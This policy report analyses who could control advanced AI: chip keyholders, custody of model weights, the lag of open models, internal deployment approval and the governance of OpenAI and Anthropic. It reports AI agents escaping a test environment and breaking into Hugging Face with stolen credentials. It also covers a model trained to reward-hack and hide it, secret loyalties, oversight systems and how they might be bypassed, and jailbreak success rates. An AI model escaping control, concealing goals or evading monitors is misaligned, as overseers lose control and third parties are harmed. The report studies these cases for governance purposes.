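Because the chips need a signed update every three months, the keyholders could stop every chip within that time by refusing to sign, or sooner if they first shortened the interval, which the design permits. The designer therefore has to decide both who may sign and what happens if they don't.

A single chip vendor would be the simplest keyholder. Nvidia could quickly issue fixes for most of the world's AI compute. But its stakes in AI companies would give it reasons to favour some customers, and the US government could order it to use the keys. Vendor control also makes little sense for Google, which designs its own chips and would therefore hold the keys to the controls on itself.

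If one state held the keys, it could force vendors to obey a public rule, which might restrain a company that had become too powerful for the courts to control. But a president who controlled the agency holding the keys could also cut off compute to rivals, critics or uncooperative regional governments. Foreign buyers would have good reason to buy chips elsewhere.

**Several states** could share control through a treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits in the hardware with chip registries and licences. Gomes wants an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to oversee checks on chips so that people could use open-weight models more safely. If every state had to approve a change, none could tighten the rules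 alone. But if chips needed approved updates to keep running, any one state could stop them all by withholding its signature.

**Requiring signatures from several independent keyholders** would reduce both dangers but not remove them. If four of five had to sign, any two could still stop the chips by refusing. The keyholders could include a legislature's auditor, a court, a competing developer and a foreign government. The country that hosts the data centres would keep an advantage under any arrangement, because its police could enter the buildings and its grid operators could cut the power.

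A designer could limit the off switch by letting the chips continue under the last agreed rules if nobody signed. The vendor and one auditor might approve an urgent repair, while a new restriction would need four signatures and a delay. But a security flaw could remain open while the keyholders argued. Petrie and colleagues also consider irrevocably allowed workloads, which no later rule could forbid, and lighter rules for small clusters. Both would protect ordinary users from a captured keyholder.

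Open standards would help outsiders trust the system, because any vendor could build the public design and any state could look for hidden controls in it. Inspectors would still need to check that the manufactured chips matched the published design. The design would also have to specify whose signatures the chip accepted. In one version Ansari describes, the manufacturer stores the public keys in permanent memory, so nobody could replace an untrustworthy keyholder without replacing the chip or relying on a succession rule built in from the start.

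A chip could carry a limited allowance of operations, after which its owner would need a new signed licence to keep using it. Authorities that shared control of licensing would face a similar choice about how many of them must approve each licence. If approval had to be unanimous, one captured authority could stop a rival's chips by refusing. Letting any authority issue a licence alone would prevent this, but every owner could then apply to the most lenient one.

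Using the hardware only to prove claims would avoid creating an off switch. Courts, customers and other governments would have to act on what they learned. A society whose courts still work is safer starting this way, because a flawed proof system is much easier to abandon than an off switch that someone has seized.

### Testing whether the controls restrain anyone

Good evidence that a control works would be a powerful owner trying to get around it and failing. One useful experiment would be to give a well-funded team physical possession of the chips and months to extract their keys. This can't be done yet because no one has built a chip with metering good enough for governance.

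Another would measure how often monitors catch a company that disguises its work. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but under cooperative conditions. Ansari found no systematic test against deliberate evasion and no published rate of false alarms for power monitoring. His *Beyond Training* finds that 15 of 20 controls on models in use have commercial building blocks, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

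The political evidence is less encouraging than the technical progress. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reporting of large training runs and computing clusters, but his successor revoked it in January 2025. Later that year Nvidia led lobbying, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act, a chip-export measure, from the defence bill. The Business Times attributes the renewed support for controls in December 2026 partly to anger at Nvidia's chief executive over possible smuggling.

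Export controls are the closest thing to a real test. They stop Nvidia from openly selling its best chips to China, although the company wants to. But smugglers still get around them, and Gomes describes one network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This evidence concerns companies and foreign buyers under rules that the US government can change, and no hardware control has yet restrained a government that held the keys.

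## Custody and release of model weights

A challenger with plenty of chips still needs a good model to run on them, and a few companies keep the best models to themselves. A model is physically easy to copy, so sharing or stealing one takes little effort and is hard to undo. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*), which would fit on a single hard drive at one byte each.

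### Five ways to hold a model

| Who holds the weights | What a holder can do | Can anyone reverse the arrangement? |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Run, retrain, sell, withhold or delete the model | Yes |
| One company with outside co-signatories | Run the model freely, but copy or retrain it only with outsiders' consent | Yes, if the parties agree |
| A company and an escrow agent | The agent stores a sealed copy and hands it over after an agreed event | Yes, until the handover |
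| Several trusted institutions | Run, study and retrain their own copies | Only if every holder deletes every copy |
| Anyone | Run, alter and pass on the model | No |

Encryption could enforce the requirement for co-signatories' consent. The company would encrypt the stored weights and split the key with these outsiders, so that nobody could load the model onto new machines alone. This would restrain the company without creating a rival, because the co-signatories could not run the model themselves. However, while a model is serving customers, its weights sit decrypted in the memory of the company's own servers, where an administrator might copy them. Preventing this would require hardware that blocks the export of weights.

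Software buyers already use escrow in case a supplier goes bankrupt. For a frontier model, a handover could be triggered by insolvency, a refusal to admit auditors, or a court's finding that the company had broken the law. Someone has to decide whether the triggering event has happened, and a lawsuit about it could last longer than the model remains useful. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026 and replaced it with Fable 5.2 ten weeks later, so an escrow agent that updated its copy once a year would usually hold an outdated model. The recipient would also need chips and the software that runs the model.

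If several institutions hold copies of the weights, each can match the others if it has enough compute, but there are more places to steal the weights from. A holder that promises to delete its copy cannot easily prove that it has done so. Publishing the weights spreads access the most. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) says this gives anyone with the skills and resources a "wide-ranging and permanent ability" to use and change the model.

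### Custody inside a company

For most frontier models, custody depends on one company's internal controls. The basic control is to separate duties so that no single person can complete a dangerous action. An engineer who asks to copy the weights should not be able to approve the request, and the administrator who runs the servers should not hold the decryption keys. The servers should also log every attempt to read, copy or retrain the weights, and immediately send each entry to a store that the company's administrators cannot edit. Otherwise a thief with administrator rights could delete the evidence.

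The digital fingerprint that Forethought recommends is a short number calculated from all the weights using a standard formula. Nobody can recover the weights from the number, so the company can safely deposit it with a court, an auditor or a competitor. Changing even one weight produces a different number, so an inspector can later check for changes by recalculating the number from the model in use and comparing it with the deposited one.

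A matching fingerprint does not prove that the model is safe. Someone could have trained a secret loyalty into the model before the deposit, and a dishonest company could show the inspector a clean copy while running a different model. Legitimate updates change the fingerprint too, so the company has to deposit a new one for each version and record who approved the change.

Forethought wants a developer's security to be "robust against senior executives". Ordinary corporate security does not meet this standard, because a chief executive can order an exception or dismiss the head of security. A company could give its executives no direct access to the weights, put their requests through the same approvals as everyone else's, send alarms straight to the board and an outside auditor, and require the board's consent to dismiss the head of security. An executive who cannot copy the weights may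 still misuse them, for instance by ordering a version without guardrails, so the approvals and logs have to cover retraining as well as copying.

Better protection against theft can leave fewer people in control. Suppose 500 researchers can copy the weights, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 39%. If only five people can copy them, it falls to 0.5%. A board worried about spies would choose five, but if those five were also the only people who could use the model, nobody else would see what they did with it. Forethought warns that executives or officials could cite security to demand exclusive access to the newest systems.

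A company can avoid much of this conflict by separating the power to copy a model from the power to use and examine it. All 500 researchers could question the model, test it and read the log through an interface, without receiving a copy of the weights. Some safety research requires looking inside the model, but researchers could do that on secure machines from which they cannot take anything away. A leader who cites security as a reason to stop researchers using a model should therefore have to explain why securing the weights is not enough.

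### The restricted release of Mythos

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and gave access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, whose partners included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. The partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

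Through Glasswing, Anthropic let several chosen partners use Mythos, a model with a dangerous capability, but kept control of the weights. It could therefore end a partner's access, and sharing access did not create more places from which the weights could be stolen. The drawback was that one company decided who could repair their systems first, without public criteria set by law. Glasswing was also a much weaker protection against capture than giving independent institutions their own copies of the weights. If Anthropic had misused Mythos, its partners would have had some experience of what the model could do, but Anthropic could have cut them off.

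The head start was short, because by September the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, had released the weights of GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks by itself. Uren (2026) had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that such progress left little point in arguing about who should have Mythos. That seems too strong, because five months is long enough to fix many flaws. But the value of a restricted release depends on how fast the partners repair the flaws they find and distribute the repairs to users.

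### How far behind open models are

Open weights could keep the leader's power open to challenge by giving everyone a model almost as good as the leader's. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open models trail proprietary ones, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on one scale. For each open model, he found the first publicly available proprietary model with an equal or higher score and counted the days between the two releases.

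On 3 December 2026, the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, so the company was closer to the frontier than the weights' release date suggests.

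Epoch AI researchers Emberson and Edwards found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January on Epoch's general capabilities index. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, according to Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), which uses a version of the index built from cyber tests. In October the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). By then the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart, who summarised the result in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

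The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of how far open-weight models trail the frontier on cyber tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held. On three new simulated networks, the open model did about as well as a closed model from June.

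The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the test used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may understate the lag.

| Source | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
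| Raschka | General abilities, December 2026 | 3 months (best Chinese), 6 months (best American) |
| Emberson and Edwards | General abilities, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cyber, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months (public), 8–10 months (private) |

### What three months could be worth

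A three-month lag matters more the faster the leader progresses. If AI made the leader's research four times faster, a three-month lag would equal 12 months of progress at today's pace.

The average lag of four months corresponds to 8 points on Epoch's general index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the frontier gains roughly 2 points a month. At that rate, a three-month lag equals 6 points. If progress were four times as fast, the same lag would equal 24 points, about three times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

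This calculation assumes that the lag stays at three months, which is plausible if followers mainly wait for a new model and then imitate it. If only the leader sped up, the lag would grow. In six months the leader would make 24 months of progress at today's pace, while a follower that started three months behind would make six and end up 21 months behind. But if followers did their own research and sped up just as much, they could cover the original three months of progress in about three weeks. The worst case for contestability is therefore a leader that uses its newest model to speed up research and keeps that model from everyone else.

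None of the published estimates of how far open models trail the frontier includes unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company's staff use a model for three months before customers can, an open model three months behind the public frontier is six months behind the model the staff are using. If research were running four times faster, those six months would equal two years of progress at today's pace.

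### What a download leaves out

Anyone who downloads a model's weights still needs chips to run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing Kimi K3 at one byte per weight takes at least 35 H100s, and running it takes additional memory. Many companies and universities could afford that, but they could not match an actor running the same model on a million chips. If one of them and that actor used the model to look for flaws in each other's software, the actor with a million chips could search far more code.

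Moonshot lacked the chips to serve its own model, Kimi K3. It stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights allowed other companies to host Kimi K3 on their own hardware. Smaller models are easier to run, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from at most a year earlier.

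Downloading a model's weights also doesn't enable someone to build the next model. Gomes points out that a country can run someone else's model cheaply without gaining the ability to train or align one. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders who want to know whether a developer trained a secret loyalty into such a model can examine its weights, but not everything used to train it.

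Open weights protect customers well against a supplier that raises its prices or withdraws its service, because customers can keep running the models they have already downloaded. They protect much less against a leading developer with a secret model and far more chips. Open weights also depend on a few companies continuing to publish them.

### Why Chinese developers stay close

The best open models are Chinese, although the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China. One reason is that training a single model takes only a small part of a country's chips. China had about two million H100-equivalents of AI compute at the end of 2025. Under the assumptions in the earlier comparison with public supercomputers, a tenth of that could perform 10²⁶ training operations in about two weeks, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took. American companies use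 much of their extra compute for experiments and serving customers. A follower can skip many of the experiments because the leader's products show which abilities are achievable.

Another reason is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. This can be much cheaper than discovering good answers by trial and error. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

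The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report in November on American companies' use of Chinese models. The two Republican chairmen wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect outputs from American models. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on this practice. Testing that conclusion directly would require training the same model with and without American outputs, which only the developers can do.

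Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores suggest that copying is not the whole explanation. According to Willison, when Moonshot launched the model, Artificial Analysis rated it above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and below only Claude Opus 5.5. A developer that only imitated one of those models would struggle to overtake it, though a developer that learned from several might combine their strengths.

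The amount of distillation matters for capture because a follower can distil only a model it can query. An American company that kept its best model for internal use could leave Chinese developers behind if they rely heavily on distillation, but would slow them much less if they rely mostly on their own research. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training directly on user feedback as another way for closed developers to pull ahead. It attributes the long-run gap more to economics than to ability, since someone has to keep paying for models that anyone can download.

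### Misuse of open models

A developer that publishes weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, block an attacker's account or withdraw the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the US government's AI testing centre also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open model so far.

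Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 in an isolated environment. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the model built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not reproduce the result with Chrome. Small criminal groups that could never have gained access to Mythos can afford $1,000.

On 3 November 2026, British officials were warning of a surge in cyberattacks, but experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the country's National Cyber Security Centre said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the lower cost of attacks to automated hacking tools combined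 with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models.

It is hard to say how much harm came from open weights, because some attackers apparently used closed models through resellers and could have continued if nobody had published any weights. The agency also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

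Bateman and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools. In July 2024 they knew of no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model it clearly should have withheld. That is harder to say of GLM-5.3 after the events of autumn 2026. At the end of October, Lambert reconsidered his own position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), after a series of critical vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October". He thought the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise, but he also saw overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

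Restricting open models also has drawbacks. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 to search their own systems. Gomes argues that bans would drive people to smuggled chips and unsupervised providers, where authorities see less. He also notes that the cheap method of removing a model's safety training with ten examples worked on a closed model that customers could fine-tune. However, the developer of a closed model can shut off the service.

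Bateman and colleagues recommended "precautionary friction" for the most capable models, such as releasing them in stages. A developer could first give a model to defenders, then sell monitored access, and publish the weights only when the additional risk looked acceptable. Staged release would have helped with GLM-5.3 only if Zhipu, which is not bound by American rules, had agreed to it.

### Relying on Chinese models

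The House chairmen fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models as telephone companies once depended on Huawei equipment. Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the companies' evidence. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimates that replacing one would take six months.

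The same evidence suggests that most of this dependence is fairly weak. DoorDash said it could replace the models in most of its other uses almost immediately. Both companies run the models without paying the Chinese developers or having a commercial agreement with them. A developer in Beijing cannot switch off a model on an American server, so these companies are better protected against a sudden cut-off than they would be with a closed supplier.

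A customer that does not know which model it uses is more exposed to changes it cannot see or control. It cannot check the model for hidden loyalties or plan to replace it. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. The chairmen want an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. Such a list would be useful whatever country the models came from.

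Open release has also been described as a deliberate Chinese strategy. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about cheap exports that create lasting attachment to Chinese technology. State investment funds and subsidised compute help developers bear heavy losses. However, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

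American policy is moving towards competing with Chinese open models while limiting where people use them. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure.

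An American alternative would protect users everywhere from a decision in Beijing to stop publishing model weights. Anyone who had already downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro could keep using it, but they would fall further behind the frontier until another developer published a better model. In December 2026, Amazon's Ergo was still 14 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's scale, while Claude Fable 5.2 was 31 points ahead of it.

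## Who may authorise deployment inside an AI company

A frontier company's staff usually get a new model before anyone outside does, and developers of open models can't imitate it until they can see it. Whoever approves the first internal use therefore decides when the company's exclusive access begins, and staff can immediately use the model to help develop its successor.

### One model, from training to release

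Suppose a company has just trained a model that does AI research better than its engineers, and the head of research wants her whole department to have it by Monday. At first the model is only a file in storage. Testers check it for dangerous abilities, often using versions without guardrails, and then a few dozen people try it in their daily work. Access spreads to the rest of the staff, and soon the model is running experiments for the next model with little supervision, all before customers can use it.

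A second party could have a say at every step. This is one possible arrangement:

| Step | Who must consent | Who must be told | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the finished weights | Nobody | An outside auditor, who receives their fingerprint | Nobody needs to |
| Testing without guardrails | A second research team | The board's safety committee | Any tester |
| First use by staff | The auditor and a manager outside research | The board's safety committee | The safety engineer on duty |
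| Work on the next model | The board's safety committee | A regulator and outside evaluators | The safety engineer on duty or the auditor |
| Release to customers | The board's safety committee | The public | The committee or a regulator |

A single engineer should be able to pause the model, but restarting it should require the same approvals as the original deployment. Any retrained version should go back to testing, because otherwise an executive could get approval for a harmless model and then change it.

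These reviews would slow the company down. A two-week review would have taken a fifth of the ten weeks before Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1. The longest review should therefore come before the model starts work on its successor, because the model could pass a secret loyalty on to it.

OpenAI now uses a similar sequence. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external release, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. How much this restrains OpenAI's leaders depends on who carries out the reviews and whether the chief executive can overrule them.

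### Rules and records that cover executives

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. Such rules restrain executives only if they apply to the copies that executives use. Claude's refusal to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, for example, does not hinder an executive who has a version without guardrails. A company could publish a list of the kinds of internal model that are exempt from its rules, stating why each is exempt, who approved the exemption and when it ends. An auditor could then give the same requests to the public model and a sample of internal ones. If an internal model did something the rules forbid and was not on the list, the company would have to explain why.

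The rules should also settle whose orders count in a dispute. If a board dismisses its chief executive and he refuses to go, a rule written in advance should determine whether the company's AI systems keep working for him. Otherwise, the outcome may depend on who controls the passwords at the time.

A log of computing work like the one Dean and Larsen propose could also record which model each job ran and who approved the job. Auditors could look for a small team using far more compute than its work requires, a training run that belongs to no project, or a gap in the log. They would not normally need to read what people asked the model.

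OpenAI already has much of what it would need to keep such a log. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research infrastructure, and stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system fails, so a saboteur could not keep a model running without oversight just by breaking the system. But someone with the authority to rewrite the system could still exempt their own jobs. Sending a copy of the log to an outside auditor would make that harder to hide.

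### Auditing for secret loyalties

An auditor looking for a secret loyalty does not know whom the model serves or what would trigger the loyalty. She can test the model in many situations where someone would benefit from a lie or a hidden code change, and check whether its answer depends on the person's name. She can also search the training data for examples that reward favouritism, and study the model's internal activity.

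*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) indicates how much access an auditor would need to find a model's hidden aim. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Detection may be harder in practice, because the hidden aim was not loyalty to a person and a malicious executive might hide such loyalty more carefully. The fourth team's failure is a good reason not to accept an audit carried out only through the public interface.

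The audit has to happen before the model helps build anything, and the auditor should not rely on the company's newest AI for the audit. She also needs some protection from the company, which may choose her, pay her and decide whether to rehire her. OpenAI has backed two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

Close monitoring is expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its compute costs. A leader who wanted to switch it off could truthfully say that doing so would save a lot of money.

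### What the law requires before release

California's SB 53 makes large developers explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of those risks, but they do not need its approval to use the models internally.

The legal duties mainly address AI systems that escape human control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, applies to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. A model that obeyed a chief executive's order to help him take over would not be circumventing his oversight. A law to prevent such a takeover would need to address it separately, for example by requiring companies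 to report any internal model they have exempted from their published rules.

SB 53 also prohibits companies from punishing employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a grave danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who noticed an executive copying a model might not have a job that qualifies for this protection, though California's general whistleblower law could protect him if he reported a crime. SB 53's list of recipients does not include private evaluators, who may be best able to understand the report.

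### Who appoints and dismisses whom

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation's board chooses its own members.

Peters reported in The Verge in 2024 that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would have authority to delay model launches. The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. Under the restructuring terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The terms do not clearly count use by staff as a release. The Foundation was a weak check on the company at first, because nearly everyone on its board, including the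 chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board.

Anthropic has had a different arrangement since it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It is also a public benefit corporation, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form permits directors to consider the public without making them accountable to it. Anthropic therefore gave a trust the power to elect and remove most of the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees should have no financial interest in the company. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) describes how they elect four of the seven directors, though one of those seats requires an additional approval. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms, and existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote.

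Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which decides the other three board seats. If a majority of the founders cannot agree how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportion as those of the ordinary shares. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no general vote. These arrangements help the trust and the founders resist investors who want faster releases, and also prevent shareholders from removing either.

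| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | The Foundation elects all of them | The trust elects four, and the founders' share decides three |
| Who chooses those guardians | The Foundation's board chooses its own members | The trustees choose new trustees |
| Who can stop a release | The Foundation's safety committee, or the company | The company's board or management |
| What the guardians have done | The non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, then took him back | The trust has appointed directors |

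The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A trustee who objected to an internal deployment would have to persuade the directors or replace them. In October 2026, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from a stock-exchange rule requiring an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. Trustees must notify that committee before they appoint a new trustee, so Amodei, a founder, hears about each candidate in advance, though this notice doesn't give her a veto.

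### How guardians can lose their majority

A vacant board seat can weaken a trust's control of a company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines the company's charter as it stood in early October, before the public offering. The trust was entitled to elect a majority of the board, four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie. He would therefore have won any dispute that split the directors by who had elected them. An automatic deadline for filling vacancies, or a rule that gives the remaining trust directors the missing vote, would prevent this.

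Outsiders have long suspected that somebody could overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued in 2024 that Anthropic would have published the trust agreement if its terms were strong. Under the October charter, shareholders could not convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent, so any way of overriding the trust had to be in the agreement, which was still secret. Mowshowitz (2026) read the registration statement and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees hold a class of shares that votes only on certain matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders need their employees' support to remove the trust's check.

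OpenAI's experience suggests that founders can gain the power to authorise deployment. The non-profit's board dismissed co-founder Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision, according to Fortune (2026). The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its staff.

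If AI could do the staff's work, a threat by staff to resign would matter less. A board would then have a better chance of enforcing its dismissal of a chief executive if the AI systems followed the board's orders, but almost no chance if they followed the chief executive's.

Making guardians impossible to remove also creates risks. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune that members of the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream brand owned by Unilever, could do "whatever they wanted", regardless of the harm to the parent company. Trustees with that much freedom could abuse their power over advanced AI, and someone trying to capture the company could focus on winning over three of five trustees instead of thousands of employees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by the trust's legal designers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance,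 calls the trust a "modest experiment".

### OpenAI's September pause

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also reports early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under the company's safety rules. In August OpenAI paused some of its work and began rewriting those rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to do the same, arguing that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause.

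OpenAI's larger pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments required of aviation and nuclear engineers, but it admits that AI is not ready for that standard.

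OpenAI has since begun training its frontier models without live internet access, and a training job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

The pause is good evidence that a leading developer can stop its most valuable work when it wants to. OpenAI says that stopping hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The pause lasted eleven days, about an eighth of the three-month gap between the leading model and the best open one, so the harm was real but bearable. The pause is much weaker evidence about capture, because OpenAI describes it as the company's own decision. A useful test would be an occasion when the safety committee ordered a halt and Altman wanted to continue.

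The events of August also showed a weakness of rules that a company writes for itself. OpenAI was free to rewrite its safety rules just as Astra approached their highest threshold. It combined the rewrite with a pause and stricter monitoring, so there is no reason to assume that it meant to weaken the rules, but a leader with worse motives would have been equally free to rewrite them.

Anthropic's commitments have also depended on its leaders' judgement. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the company's first safety policy, from 2023, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 registration statement to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow its progress unless its competitors do too.

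### The three dismissals

On 1 October, the day the pause ended, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals are often dated to 9 October, but that is when OpenAI made its public statement about them.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

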